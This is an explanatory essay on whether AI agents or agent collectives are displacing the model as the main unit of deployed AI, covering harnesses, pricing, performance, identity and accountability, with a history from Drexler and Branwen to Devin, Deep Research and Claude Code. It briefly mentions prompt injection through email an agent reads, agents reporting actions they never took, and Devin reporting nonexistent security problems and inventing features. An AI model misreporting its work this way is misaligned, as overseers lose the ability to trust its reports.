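# Will AI agents or agent collectives replace the model as the main unit of deployed AI?

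## Models, agents and collectives, and four tests of the main unit

An AI model is a trained neural network, a very large set of numbers (the weights) that turns input text or images into output. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. Until about 2025, the model was what most people meant by an AI product. They typed into a chat window and read a model's reply. Software firms paid for access to a model through a programming interface, testers ranked models, and legislators drafted duties for the companies that trained them. Since then, a growing share of AI has reached users as agents. An agent is a model running inside software that lets it pursue a goal over many steps and take actions such as searching a database or sending an email. Some developers use several agents on one job, and a few have used thousands.

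The question of whether agents or groups of agents will replace the model as the main unit of deployed AI involves commerce, engineering and law, and people who disagree about it are often measuring different things.

"Harness" and "scaffold" both refer to software around a model, but people define them differently. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) was written after a member of the company's staff heard many explanations of the two words at a research conference and found that they did not converge. *What makes a harness a harness* (De Macedo, 2026) traces "harness", the older word, from armour to the straps that tie a horse to a cart, then to the "test harness" in which programmers run code under controlled conditions, then to the suites that grade AI models, and only recently to the layer that makes a model act. The broadest current sense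 is the most useful one for this dispute, and *The Evolution of the Agent Harness* (McAteer, 2026) adopts it. In this sense, the harness is everything around the model that lets it act: instructions, tools, memory, permissions, and the rules for what text reaches the model at each step. An agent is then a model plus a harness.

### One invoice, layer by layer

Suppose a customer emails a supplier to complain that an invoice charges for 120 cartons when only 100 arrived. The supplier has an agent reading its accounts inbox.

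The lowest level is the model itself, a set of weights. Given the text of the email, the model produces more text, perhaps a remark that the dispute concerns quantity and a request to see the invoice, but it cannot open the invoice. According to Hugging Face, a model on its own has no memory between calls and no loop. It can output a request to use a tool, but other software has to carry that request out.

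Few companies own machines that could run a leading model, so the supplier's software reaches the model through an inference service. Inference means running a trained model to get output. *Your Agent Is Not the Model* (Wright, 2026) gives Amazon's Bedrock and Anthropic's programming interface as examples. The service passes each request to the model, returns the text and tracks the charges, usually by the token, a small piece of text that models read and write.

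The harness sits above the service and runs the agent loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes that loop for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the same steps apply to the invoice example. The harness builds a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the customer's email. The model processes the prompt and returns either a final message or a tool call. Here it first returns a call for the invoice. The harness fetches the invoice, appends the result (120 cartons) and sends the whole prompt back to the model, which then returns a call for the delivery note. The note shows 100 cartons, and on the third pass the model returns a call to open a new dispute case. On the fourth pass it writes a reply to the customer with no further tool calls, which ends the loop. McAteer traces this pattern of reasoning, acting and observing to ReAct, a prompting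 method from October 2022.

Codex sends the full history with every request because it does not rely on the server to keep anything between requests. When the model writes the reply to the customer, its only record of having asked for the delivery note is therefore in the prompt, which grows with each pass. Every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens for one call, so once the history passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version.

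De Macedo sets four conditions for a harness: the loop, an interface to tools, active management of what enters the context window, and at least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions. Without such a control, an agent can report a credit that it never issued, and nothing will catch the error. The boundary between a model and an agent is blurred in the simplest systems. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats a single call to a model as a degenerate case of an agent, with one answer and no outside action, and Wright counts even ChatGPT's chat interface as a harness. So the chat products of the early 2020s already had a thin harness, and the dispute is about what changed as the harness grew.

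Companies already sell agents for this job. ServiceNow, which makes workplace software, has an *Invoice dispute intake assistant AI agent* that finds the invoice, identifies the line the customer disputes, opens a case and offers ways to resolve it. The agent can resolve only disputes over quantity, and it offers to pass other requests to a human.

A second agent can check the first agent's work. ServiceNow's *Invoice dispute support assistant AI agent* could do this, since it validates a dispute case, finds similar ones and can close the case. But the check is of little use if the second agent reads only the first agent's message. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates an agent's report from the outcome. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation. Similarly, an agent checking work on an invoice has to read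 the ledger.

An agent collective is any group of agents that share a task or interact in a shared setting. If a purchasing agent had sent the customer's complaint, it would form a collective with the agents handling that complaint. A team has between two and about a hundred members, all working on one task, and a swarm has hundreds or thousands. SAP's *Accounts Receivable Assistant* is a team. It coordinates six ready-made agents, including one that creates dispute cases from emails and another that recommends how to resolve them. A person may still make the final decision. SAPinsider's *Meet the Experts* described a demonstration in which SAP's software interpreted a dispute email, opened a ticket and suggested cancelling the invoice or crediting the shipping fees, then left the choice to a human.

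### Where the memory, the permissions and the bill sit

The weights hold what the model learned in training, such as what an invoice is. Details of the case, such as the missing cartons, are stored outside them. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that splits an agent into a log of everything that has happened, a loop that calls the model, and a sandbox (a closed-off environment where the model's code runs). If the loop crashes halfway through the dispute, a new one reads the log and resumes from the last entry. Memory across disputes is separate, and the customer can do without it. ServiceNow, for example, ships its intake agent with long-term memory switched off.

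Permissions are also outside the weights. ServiceNow's intake agent has about eighty data access roles, which govern the records it can reach, while the support agent has two. In Anthropic's design, a vault holds the credentials for outside services and a proxy uses them on the agent's behalf, so the loop never handles them. (Anthropic calls only the loop the harness, but in the broad sense the harness includes the vault.) A harness can also describe permissions to the model in the prompt, as Codex does, but the description doesn't enforce them. Bolin warns that the Codex sandbox covers only Codex's own command-line tool, and that other tools must enforce their own limits.

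The charges start at the inference service, which bills by the token. Whether the supplier is also billed by the token depends on who sold it the agent.

### Three candidates

Defenders of the model as the main unit can accept all of this and still argue that the harness is routine engineering. In their view, the model does the hard part of handling the dispute, which is interpreting the email, detecting that 120 and 100 do not match, and working out what to do. Any competent firm, they argue, can write a loop and a database query, and some add that models take over the functions of their harnesses over time. They conclude that anyone who wants to know what an AI product can do, or what dangers it carries, should look at the model.

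*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) states the rival view most strongly, holding that agency comes from the coupling of the model with its surroundings, not from the model alone. The model can interpret the customer's email, but it cannot credit the customer without tools and permissions. On this view, the agent is the smallest unit that can do the job, so it is the unit to buy, test and regulate.

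That reasoning may also apply to groups of agents. If one agent opens the case, another checks it and a third writes to the customer, only the group as a whole resolves the dispute. Its success depends on how the work is divided and which agent checks which. Single agents then become components, as models did on the agent view, and the collective is the main unit.

### Four tests

"Main unit" can mean what customers buy, what explains performance, what keeps an identity over time, or what is held accountable under the rules. There is no reason to expect one candidate to be the main unit in all four senses.

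Price lists give the most direct evidence on what customers buy. Computacenter (2026), a reseller to the British public sector, lists ServiceNow's AI by the "assist", with a pack of up to 500,000 assists a year at £10,125 a month. Salesforce's *Flex Credits Rate Card* (2025) charges 20 credits for a standard agent action, but it also prices prompts to language models, from 2 credits for a basic prompt to 16 for an advanced one. Other sellers charge separately for the agent and the model. Alibaba Cloud bills half a yuan for each hour that an agent runs and adds the model's tokens on a separate line, and Anthropic, according to TrueFoundry, charges its ordinary token rates plus $0.08 an hour. Across these lists, agents have their own prices, but models are still priced too. The lists also show only one sale in a chain, since the supplier with the carton problem buys an agent from a company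 that has itself bought access to a model. ServiceNow's *Third Party LLM Model Cards*, for example, cover models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that ServiceNow offers without training or modifying them.

Testing performance requires an experiment that changes the model while holding the harness fixed, then changes the harness while holding the model fixed, and compares how much each change moves the success rate. Both effects have to exceed the variation between reruns of the same model in the same harness on the same tasks. This variation is considerable. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 75 percent of trials and so gets through three in a row only about 42 percent of the time (0.75³). A deeper difficulty is that model and harness interact. Developers often tune the two together, and a harness that suits one model may hamper another, in which case neither accounts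 for a fixed share of the result. Wright's list of common faults has the same ambiguity. Bad reasoning may come from the model or from the context that the harness supplied, and a malformed tool call may come from either the model or the harness.

There is nonetheless reason to expect the model to matter a great deal in long tasks, because errors compound. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and nothing repairs a failed step, a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. McAteer calculates that an agent with 95 percent reliability per step would complete a twenty-step task about 36 percent of the time. At 99 percent, it would succeed about 82 percent of the time. A modest gain in the model's reliability at each step can therefore make a useless agent usable with no change to the harness. But it is a strong assumption that nothing repairs a failed step, since verifiers and second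 agents are meant to catch and correct such failures.

The third test concerns replacement. A ServiceNow administrator can switch the provider of the model under every agent at once, choosing among Claude, OpenAI's models, Gemini and ServiceNow's own service. The invoice agent keeps its name, tools and roles. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, argue that an agent should persist through such a change. They point out that "model plus harness" describes what produces an agent's behaviour now, but not what has to continue for it to be the same agent next month. They propose that what has to continue is a triple (*I*, *M*, *B*): an identity record, a memory, and a "body" of code, prompts, tools and policies. The model, the software that runs the loop and the host machine are replaceable. (Much of this "body" belongs to the harness in the broad sense of the word,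 so in that sense part of the harness carries the identity.) They moved a working agent from Codex to Claude with its identity record, memory and task numbers intact.

On this account, a name and a memory are not enough, because anyone can copy them. Two copies of the invoice agent on two servers would have the same name and history, and each might credit the customer for twenty cartons. Zhao and Zhao therefore add a traceable lineage and a rule that only one copy has authority to act. They do not claim that an agent behaves the same after the move, and there is evidence that it may not.

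Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, gave three models the same persona, rules and short memory of having resisted pressure at work. They first asked each agent how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, then gave it a compliance decision to make, then challenged its choice. Across 5,760 runs in twelve regulated fields, including some without the persona and memory for comparison, some model swaps changed the decisions more than a rerun did, while others made no measurable difference. Every model had said beforehand that it would comply fully. The persona and memory improved conduct considerably on one model but hardly at all on the other two. The study tested only compliance and used another model as the judge, but its result is enough to refute the assumption that an agent's files preserve its character when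 the model changes. ServiceNow does not make that assumption and, in *Select the LLM for AI agents and agentic workflows*, instructs administrators to test existing agents after any change of model.

The underlying model can become noticeable even when nobody has replaced it. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) documents long-running agents that resumed a session and identified themselves as "Claude, an AI assistant" instead of the persona their operator had assigned, although the conversation otherwise seemed in order. The evidence comes from one model family in one deployment. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, instead locates identity in a virtual entity tied to a conversation's thread of memory. On that account, the customer would seem to meet a new interlocutor with each new thread, however the supplier records it.

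The last test is about accountability, which involves both who is responsible and what the rules regulate. Software cannot pay a fine, so a person or company answers for a wrongly issued credit. That might be the developer of the model, the provider that built the agent, or the deployer, in this case the supplier that put the agent to work and gave it access to the ledger. Lawmakers also have to choose what to regulate. A law can attach duties to a model, for instance above a compute threshold (a set amount of training computation), to a system in use, or to a kind of action such as moving money. Collectives make that choice harder. Suppose the first agent issues a credit on the assumption that the second will check the delivery note, and the second closes the case on the assumption that the first already has. Each followed its instructions, so inspecting the agents one at a time would reveal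 nothing wrong.

### Why the answers diverge

Each test depends on something different. Buyers pay for what they can specify and compare, and a finance department can specify a resolved dispute much more easily than it can compare sets of model weights. Administrative identity depends on records kept outside the model. Accountability tends to fall on whoever has control, which the developer, the provider and the deployer share.

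The performance test is the tricky one to apply, because a component can be indispensable without explaining why some agents perform better than others. If every rival invoice agent ran on the same model, the differences among them would have to come from their harnesses, even though none would work without the model. If the harnesses were alike and the models differed, the models would explain the differences. The result depends on which component varies in the market at the time, so it can change without any change in how agents work.

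A model can therefore remain technically decisive even when it is no longer what customers pay for. ServiceNow's customers may buy assists and never choose a model, but the administrator's choice of provider applies to all agents and workflows, so changing it can alter the behavior of every agent in the company at once.

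## 2019 to 2024: AI sold as a model, and the first agents that failed

The debate over whether advanced AI would take the form of agents began before AI agents were on sale. Writers on AI safety had mostly pictured a very capable AI as a single agent that improves itself and pursues open-ended goals. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed that it would more likely be a large collection of services. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as something that performs a bounded task with limited time and resources.

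Drexler gives the example of a translation system, which takes in one text, puts out another, and then finishes. To translate very well, it might need to know a lot about history, chemistry and psychology. But it doesn't need plans about the future of the world, and developers who optimise it for quality and cost will tend to eliminate any computation spent on them.

Drexler argued that AI could improve itself without becoming an open-ended agent, which some people thought almost unavoidable. He reasoned that AI research consists of human tasks, so if AI can automate human tasks bit by bit, it can automate AI research too, without any one system rewriting itself. He also thought there was little incentive to build open-ended agents, though others considered them too valuable to forgo. People want specific tasks done, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and he thought a collection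 of AI services, including one that develops new services, could do them all. Developers could also test the parts separately and have independent systems check one another. He conceded that somebody would probably build an open-ended agent anyway unless actively prevented, and that no clear line separates such an agent from a safe service.

Drexler counts task-focused agents as one class of service, so his account does not rule out agents in the ordinary commercial sense. The invoice agent, which handles a dispute and stops, would belong to that class.

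The best-known reply, Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, predates the report. It argues against Holden Karnofsky's proposal that advanced AI could stay in "tool mode". A tool works out the best action and displays it, as Google Maps displays a route, while an agent also carries it out. Branwen argues that competition will favour agents because the person who approves each of a tool's actions becomes the bottleneck. If that person accounts for half the delay in a trading system, even infinitely fast software can only double the system's speed. The person may eventually make the results worse as well. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, Branwen writes that human mistakes increasingly decided games from around 2007.

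Branwen also expects agents to be more intelligent, since an AI that can choose what data to collect, how long to compute and which outside resources to consult should learn better than one that can't. A short proof also shows that the best agent is never worse than the best tool, since an agent can always decline to act and then does just what a tool does. Branwen acknowledges that the proof assumes the agent has learned when not to act, and the first commercial agents had not learned this.

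Neither argument quite refutes Drexler, because a service can act without waiting for approval and can choose its own data within the limits of its task. A refutation would have to show that customers gain by removing those limits. Branwen comes closest when he remarks that investors want "a money pump", not advice on which stock to buy. Somebody will want to tell an AI to go and make money, and that instruction is hard to write as a bounded service.

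### One network, rented to everybody

The market first went in a direction neither writer had described. In June 2020 OpenAI began to offer access to its language model GPT-3 through a programming interface. Customers sent text and got back a continuation, and the same model could translate, summarise, answer questions or write simple code, depending on what they sent. In 2021 researchers at Stanford introduced the term "foundation model" for a network that a developer trains once on broad data and others adapt to many tasks.

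Training a separate system for each of *n* tasks costs *nC* if each system costs *C*. A shared network has a large training cost *F* and a small cost *c* to adapt it to each task, for a total of *F* + *nc*. It is cheaper once *n* exceeds *F*/(*C* − *c*), and *c* is close to zero when adapting the network takes only a paragraph of instructions. So a few firms with very large training budgets could rent one network to everybody.

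Drexler was right that AI would reach customers as bounded services, since a request to GPT-3 begins and ends much as a translation does. But he had expected products built for specific purposes from different components, and most of these services used the same model with different instructions. GPT-3 also fit poorly with Branwen's argument, because it had become more capable than its predecessors by predicting text, without taking actions. Yet it could imitate an agent so well that Branwen, in a later note to the essay, stopped regarding the danger of agents arising inside tools as mostly theoretical.

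ChatGPT brought the same arrangement to the public in November 2022. At this stage the model could reasonably be called the main unit of deployed AI, since developers paid for a named model and better models gave visibly better answers.

In *The Model is Not the Product*, a short post from November 2023, software engineer Matt Rickard noted that users were querying models directly and gave several reasons why this would end. Customers buy a "whole product", which might be software with services attached or AI fitted to the work of one trade. Getting a model to cite sources or use a company's private data takes a lot of infrastructure outside the model. Chat may also be the wrong interface for many jobs, as the lukewarm reception of voice assistants suggested. Finally, people who type directly into a model can get around its instructions, which is known as prompt injection, so Rickard expected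 products to put more software between users and models.

The point about prompt injection is only partly right. Extra software does hide the model from the user, but an agent that reads a company's email takes in text from strangers, which may contain instructions. Rickard's other reasons are better, and he tested them against the obvious counterexample, Google, whose product was also a plain box in front of very good technology. He answered that Google's revenue came from its advertising network, while free services and a trusted brand protected its core business. But Rickard was arguing about what people buy, not about what explains performance.

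### The case for compound systems

An argument about performance followed in February 2024, in an essay on the blog of Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research. Chen, Ye and Wang (2025), in *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence*, trace the term "compound AI system" to it. They write such a system as *f*(*L*, *C*, *D*), where *L* is the set of language models, *C* the other components and *D* the design that connects them. (They shorten the term to CAIS, which is also Drexler's abbreviation for "comprehensive AI services". The two ideas are related, but a compound system may do only one job.)

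Databricks' *What are Compound AI Systems?* repeats the essay's four reasons for expecting gains from the system. Databricks sells software for building such systems, but two of the reasons are hard to dispute even when a seller gives them. One is that a model's knowledge stops where its training data stops, so it needs a database to learn that only 100 cartons arrived, and something outside the model to control who may see the invoice. The other is that other components can check the model's facts and the format of its output. The essay's economic reason was that a single model offers roughly one quality at one price, while a system lets the developer save money with a small model and a good search, or spend more on extra calls to a large one.

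The remaining reason, and the contentious one, is that training a larger model is slow and expensive and often brings diminishing returns, so on some tasks it should be easier to improve the system. The argument holds if engineers can improve a system faster than laboratories improve the model inside it.

Much of the evidence came from systems that call a model many times. *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) describes two from Google. Gemini Ultra got its record score on a test of general knowledge by answering each question 32 times and taking the majority answer. AlphaCode 2 wrote up to a million candidate programs for each programming contest problem, filtered them, and placed at about the 85th percentile of human contestants.

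But extra calls can also lower accuracy, as they did for GPT-3.5 on several sets of multiple-choice questions in the same paper. Suppose a model answering two-choice questions gets half of them right 90 percent of the time and the other half 40 percent of the time. A single call scores 65 percent on average. A majority vote of three calls scores 66.2 percent, five calls score 65.4 percent, and the score keeps falling towards 50 percent as more calls are added. Voting raises accuracy on the easy questions but lowers it on the hard ones, because the majority usually settles on the answer the model already tends to give.

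The fate of Medprompt, one of the essay's examples, shows how the bet on speed could go wrong. Medprompt was a way of getting GPT-4 to answer medical exam questions without retraining it. For each question, ordinary software looked up similar solved questions and added them to the prompt, along with explanations GPT-4 had written. GPT-4 then reasoned through the question several times, with the options in a different order each time, and its most common answer was used. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023) reported that this took GPT-4 past 90 percent for the first time on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4 with Medprompt also beat Med-PaLM 2, a model Google had trained specially for medicine.

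Ten months later OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason step by step before it answers. In *From Medprompt to o1*, Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024) gave it the MedQA questions with a plain prompt. It scored 96.0 percent, against 90.2 percent for GPT-4 Turbo with all of Medprompt and 81.4 percent for GPT-4 Turbo with five fixed examples. It also led by 98.2 to 92.7 percent on a Japanese licensing exam held after its training data ended, so memorised answers can't fully explain its results. Adding solved examples to the prompt, which had been a large part of Medprompt, lowered o1-preview's score.

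This is an early case of absorption, in which training moves a skill from the harness into the weights. Work in 2023 on perfecting examples for medical questions had raised scores by about nine points, and a new model then gained more than that without the examples. The absorption was incomplete, though. Majority voting still helped o1-preview on every benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt kept a lead of about two points on one test of clinical knowledge, and the older models cost much less to run.

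### From ReAct to the GPT Store

Medprompt was used to answer questions, but other developers wanted models to take actions. The agent loop they used came from ReAct, a prompting method invented by researchers at Princeton and Google. ReAct had the model write down a thought before each action, without changing its weights, as McAteer points out. A few months later, Toolformer, from Meta, suggested that developers could instead train a model to use tools.

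In the spring of 2023, two open-source programs let the public run a language model in a loop. A user of AutoGPT typed in a goal, and the program called GPT-4 repeatedly to plan, search the web, write files and criticise its own plans. BabyAGI kept a list of tasks. It used one prompt to do the top task, another to add new tasks based on the result, and a third to reorder the list, and it repeated this cycle until the user stopped it. Both programs attracted enormous attention, but they often repeated the same steps or strayed from the goal, and users paid for every call. McAteer calls the episode "premature autonomy".

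OpenAI took a more cautious approach. Its plugins, announced in March 2023, let ChatGPT call outside services such as Expedia and Instacart during a conversation. In November it let users make their own versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs, by adding instructions, files and connections to other services. A GPT was in effect a thin harness that anyone could write in an afternoon. The GPT Store opened in January 2024, when OpenAI counted more than three million GPTs, and within a few months the company had shut down plugins in favour of GPTs. The store listed GPTs individually, but customers paid for them through a ChatGPT subscription.

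### How errors compound

Compounding errors are the usual explanation for the failures of AutoGPT and its successors. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and errors are independent and never repaired, an agent's chance of finishing *n* steps is *pⁿ*. With 95 percent reliability per step, it has about a 36 percent chance of finishing twenty steps. Higher reliability per step has a larger effect on longer tasks.

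| Reliability per step | Success over 20 steps | Success over 100 steps | Longest task with at least even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | 13 steps |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 68 steps |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 692 steps |

Raising an agent's success rate on each step from 95 to 99 percent cuts the error rate to a fifth and makes the longest feasible task about five times as long. Raising it to 99.9 percent makes that task ten times as long again.

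The harness can have an effect of similar size. Suppose a check catches four errors in five, and the agent retries each step where an error is caught, again with a 95 percent chance of success. Reliability per step rises from 95 percent to 98.8 percent (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95), and the same model now completes all twenty steps about 79 percent of the time. In 2023 such a check was hard to find. AutoGPT used the same model to make its plans and to criticise them, so it was apt to miss the same errors both times.

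Real errors are not independent either. An agent that misreads its task at the start may carry out every later step perfectly and still produce nothing useful, so the formula works better as a warning about long tasks than as a forecast for a particular agent.

### Devin

In March 2024 Cognition, a start-up with $21 million from well-known investors, announced a software engineering agent called Devin. Wu (2024), in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, wrote that Devin could carry out engineering tasks "requiring thousands of decisions" and fix its own mistakes. The first claim was plausible only if the second was true, because an agent that can't fix its mistakes must get each decision right 99.93 percent of the time to have an even chance of completing a task of a thousand decisions.

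Cognition's own figures were more modest than its language. It reported that Devin resolved 13.86 percent of the problems in SWE-bench, a test made from real bug reports and feature requests in open-source software. That was about three times the previous best, but Devin still failed to resolve about six in seven of the problems.

The fullest independent account is Answer.AI's *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025). The company's developers gave Devin twenty tasks from their own work and counted three successes, fourteen failures and three inconclusive results. Devin succeeded in copying data from Notion, a note-taking service, into a Google spreadsheet and in building a tool for checking claims about the past positions of Jupiter and Saturn. The third success was research for a chat bot. Its sample code did not quite work, but the developer had wanted only the general idea. All five attempts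 to modify an existing project failed.

The team could also find no pattern that predicted which tasks would work, which was perhaps worse than the low success rate. Somebody had to check everything, and this was slow. One developer spent several hours on Devin's attempts at a feature and then wrote it by hand in about 90 minutes. On a security review of a small codebase, Devin reported problems that did not exist, and the developer thought a single call to a language model would have done as well. When asked to put several applications into a single deployment, which the hosting service does not allow, Devin kept trying for more than a day and invented features that the service lacks. Branwen's proof that an agent can always match a tool assumes that the agent stops when it should, which Devin failed to do on the deployment task.

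With only twenty tasks, the result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 3 to 38 percent. Other testers also reported poor results. In *Testing Devin* (2024), an engineer at Liquid AI described spending $212 on ten tasks, of which Devin completed only the simplest and partly completed one other. ITPro reported that the developer Carl Brown redid the freelance job from Cognition's launch video in 36 minutes and said Devin had spent six hours failing at it.

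None of these tests show whether the model or the harness was at fault, because none changed one while holding the other fixed. There is some evidence for each. *A review of OpenAI's o1 and how we evaluate coding agents* reports that when Cognition tried o1-preview in place of GPT-4o, Devin became more likely to find the root cause of an error instead of treating its symptoms, which points to the model. But the developers at Answer.AI finished one of Devin's failed tasks by working step by step in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in model. They attributed the difference to being able to correct the work along the way, which depends on the harness. Cognition later reported that the share of Devin's code that customers accepted had doubled in a year, so the first Devin is poor evidence about its successors.

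At the time, though, many developers concluded that autonomy had been the mistake. Answer.AI went back to tools that its developers could steer. McAteer sees the same retreat across the industry in 2023 and 2024, when Cursor and GitHub Copilot let the human direct the work and used the model to speed up each step. Similarly, advocates of compound systems proposed letting ordinary code decide what happens next and calling the model only where needed. Both approaches made sense because a person or a fixed program that catches mistakes keeps them from compounding.

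The same arithmetic also supported waiting for better models, and o1-preview had just shown how much one new model could change. On that view, AutoGPT and Devin had the right design but came too early. Anthropic acted on a similar view in February 2025 with Claude Code, a coding agent that again let the model decide what to do next.

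## 2025: the argument that the model is the product

In March 2025, a month after Anthropic released Claude Code, Alexander Doria published *The Model is the Product*, an essay whose title reversed Rickard's. Doria, who trains language models at a small AI company called Pleias, argued that the companies that train models would take over much of the work, and most of the profit, of the companies that build software around them.

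Doria started from the view that general scaling was stalling. General scaling means making a model better at everything by training a larger one on more data. OpenAI had just released GPT-4.5, a very large model. He thought capabilities were growing linearly while computing costs grew geometrically, so OpenAI could not offer the model at an affordable price.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the developer rewards good results, was working better than expected. Combined with step-by-step reasoning, it had made even tiny models good at mathematics and allowed coding models to manage whole codebases. Doria called this training "opinionated" because the developer decides in advance what the model should be good at.

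Doria's last premise was that running models had become cheaper. He estimated that, with the efficiency gains made by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, the world's existing chips could supply everyone on Earth with 10,000 tokens a day from a leading model, far more than he saw demand for. He concluded that developers could not survive by selling tokens, and would have to train models for particular jobs and sell the applications themselves.

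Doria described the choice facing start-ups that wrapped software around someone else's model as "training or being trained on". The large developers could see from these products which uses customers would pay for, and the developers' models generated all the output. He complained that investors had bet almost entirely on these start-ups and treated any kind of training as a waste of money.

### How the premises have fared

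The premise about reinforcement learning has held up best. OpenAI used it on real coding tasks to train codex-1, a model it announced in May 2025 for its coding agent. An industry has grown to supply environments for this kind of training, and SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* counts more than 35 companies that sell them. Some hire programmers to copy websites such as DoorDash's so that agents can practise on them. A copy often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI bought hundreds for its ChatGPT agent.

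The premise about scaling was right about GPT-4.5 but wrong about what would follow. Andriy Burkov, who writes about machine learning, drew a narrower lesson in April 2025, after Meta's Llama 4 had also disappointed. He argued that extra size no longer helped models that had not been trained to reason through reinforcement learning. Doria went further in *A Realistic AI Timeline*, from the middle of that year, and sketched a future in which most development, including that of agents, happens in smaller models with specialised training. Development has since taken a different course. *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?*, an investor's note from September 2026, rates the best models two-thirds smarter than those of the previous November, and the leading coding agents run on general families such as Claude and GPT-6. It is hard to say how much of the gain came from scale. Lukasz Kaiser, who co-invented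 the network design behind these models, tried to explain why agents improved so suddenly around Christmas 2025. McAteer reports that he listed changes to the harness, changes to the later stages of training and new pre-trained models, but could not attribute the jump to any of them.

Token prices fell, but Doria's conclusion about demand doesn't follow once agents are using the tokens. If an agent makes fifty calls on one task and its harness resends the history each time, with an average prompt of 40,000 tokens, the task uses 2 million tokens, or two hundred times Doria's daily figure for one person. Prices also fell unevenly. According to the same investor's note, the six models that carry most of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, deliver about 77 percent of the best performance at 2.5 percent of the price of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, so developers can evidently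 still charge forty times as much for a model that provides the rest.

Doria also quoted a forecast by Naveen Rao of Databricks that every provider of closed models would stop selling access through APIs within two or three years. OpenAI at first offered Deep Research, its new research agent, only to ChatGPT subscribers, which seemed to fit the forecast. But it later sold the underlying model separately, and OpenRouter's *o3 Deep Research* lists it at $10 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The forecast period hasn't ended, but so far developers have moved into applications while continuing to sell API access.

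### How a script moves into the weights

Doria's main example was Deep Research, which OpenAI released in February 2025. It searches the web for 5 to 30 minutes and then writes a report with citations. Isa Fulford and Josh Tobin, who led the product, explained how they made it in a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *OpenAI's Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*, and their account describes absorption.

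Engineers had usually built such agents by scripting them. An engineer would draw a graph of operations in which one call to the model turns the question into search queries, ordinary code runs them, another call picks out the useful pages, and so on until a final call writes the report. Tobin had built agents like this at a start-up. He found them quick to prototype but fragile in real use, because nobody can foresee every situation a search will run into. The models were also poor at the decisions they had to make in the graph, because they had been trained only on tasks that looked similar.

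To train the routine into the model instead, a developer first needs tasks whose results it can grade. The *Deep research system card* reports that OpenAI created new browsing datasets for this purpose. The developer then gives the model a browser and a tool for running Python code, and has it attempt each task many times from start to finish, without a script. A grader scores every finished run.

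The training algorithm then changes the weights so that the choices in the better runs become more likely. In the simplest version of the method, the change in the weights *θ* is proportional to the average, over all runs, of

(*R* − *b*) Σₜ ∇ log *π*(*aₜ* | *hₜ*)

where *R* is the score of the run, *b* is the average score on that task, and *π*(*aₜ* | *hₜ*) is the probability that the model, with its present weights, gives to its output *aₜ* at step *t* after everything that came before, *hₜ*. (The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which to move the weights to raise that probability.) Suppose the model attempts a question eight times and gets it right twice, with a score of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then *b* is 0.25. Each choice in the two good runs counts for +0.75, and each choice in the six bad ones for −0.25. If both good runs gave up on a dead end early and reworded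 the query, the model becomes likelier to do so in future, although no engineer ever wrote a rule about dead ends. OpenAI's own algorithm is surely more elaborate, but it also trains on whole runs.

Once the model can reliably choose its next step, the graph is unnecessary and may get in the way, so the engineers delete it. They keep the loop, the tools and some instructions.

Doria overstated how much the model does on its own. He wrote that Deep Research searches "without any external calls, prompts or orchestration", but Fulford lists a browser and a Python tool, both of which are external. OpenAI trained the model to decide what to look for and when to stop, but the searching still happens outside it.

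It is also unclear how much the training achieved. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) reports 26.6 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, against 9.1 percent for its earlier reasoning model o1. But Deep Research had a browser and Python for that test, and the table lists neither tool for o1. On GAIA, a test of practical questions that call for web browsing and other tools, Deep Research scored 67.4 percent on a single attempt, less than four points above the previous record. Pooling 64 attempts raised this to 72.6 percent, so an old harness technique still added about five points. In the LessWrong discussion *OpenAI releases deep research agent*, a commenter suggested testing the training's contribution by having a simple script prompt a model for an outline and then for each section in turn, and seeing how much worse the report is. OpenAI's announcement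 has no such baseline.

### Claude Code, and what Anthropic deleted

In December 2024, Anthropic had already drawn the distinction Doria relied on, between "workflows", in which prewritten code directs the model, and "agents", in which the model directs its own steps and tool use. Claude Code was an agent in this sense. According to McAteer, Boris Cherny and his colleagues designed it for the abilities they expected the next model to have, rather than those of the current one. They gave the model a command line and the power to read and write files, and replaced human approval of every change with permission rules. AutoGPT had given models similar control over their own steps two years earlier, and by 2025 models had become reliable enough to use it.

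Developers then removed parts of the harness. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic said in 2026 that the team had deleted 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before any task. OpenAI did something similar with compaction, the shortening of a long history in Codex, by training GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to use it to work across several context windows. McAteer describes the whole process as a cycle in which developers train the model inside the harness, let it learn to do what the harness did, remove that part of the harness, and start again on the next thing the model can't do.

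But a large harness remained. Li, in *The 3rd Generation of Agents*, puts a leaked copy of Claude Code's source at 512,000 lines, though Doria had called the product a minimalistic terminal integration. Instructions to the model are easy to delete when the model no longer needs them, but most of the software in an agent does something other than instruct the model.

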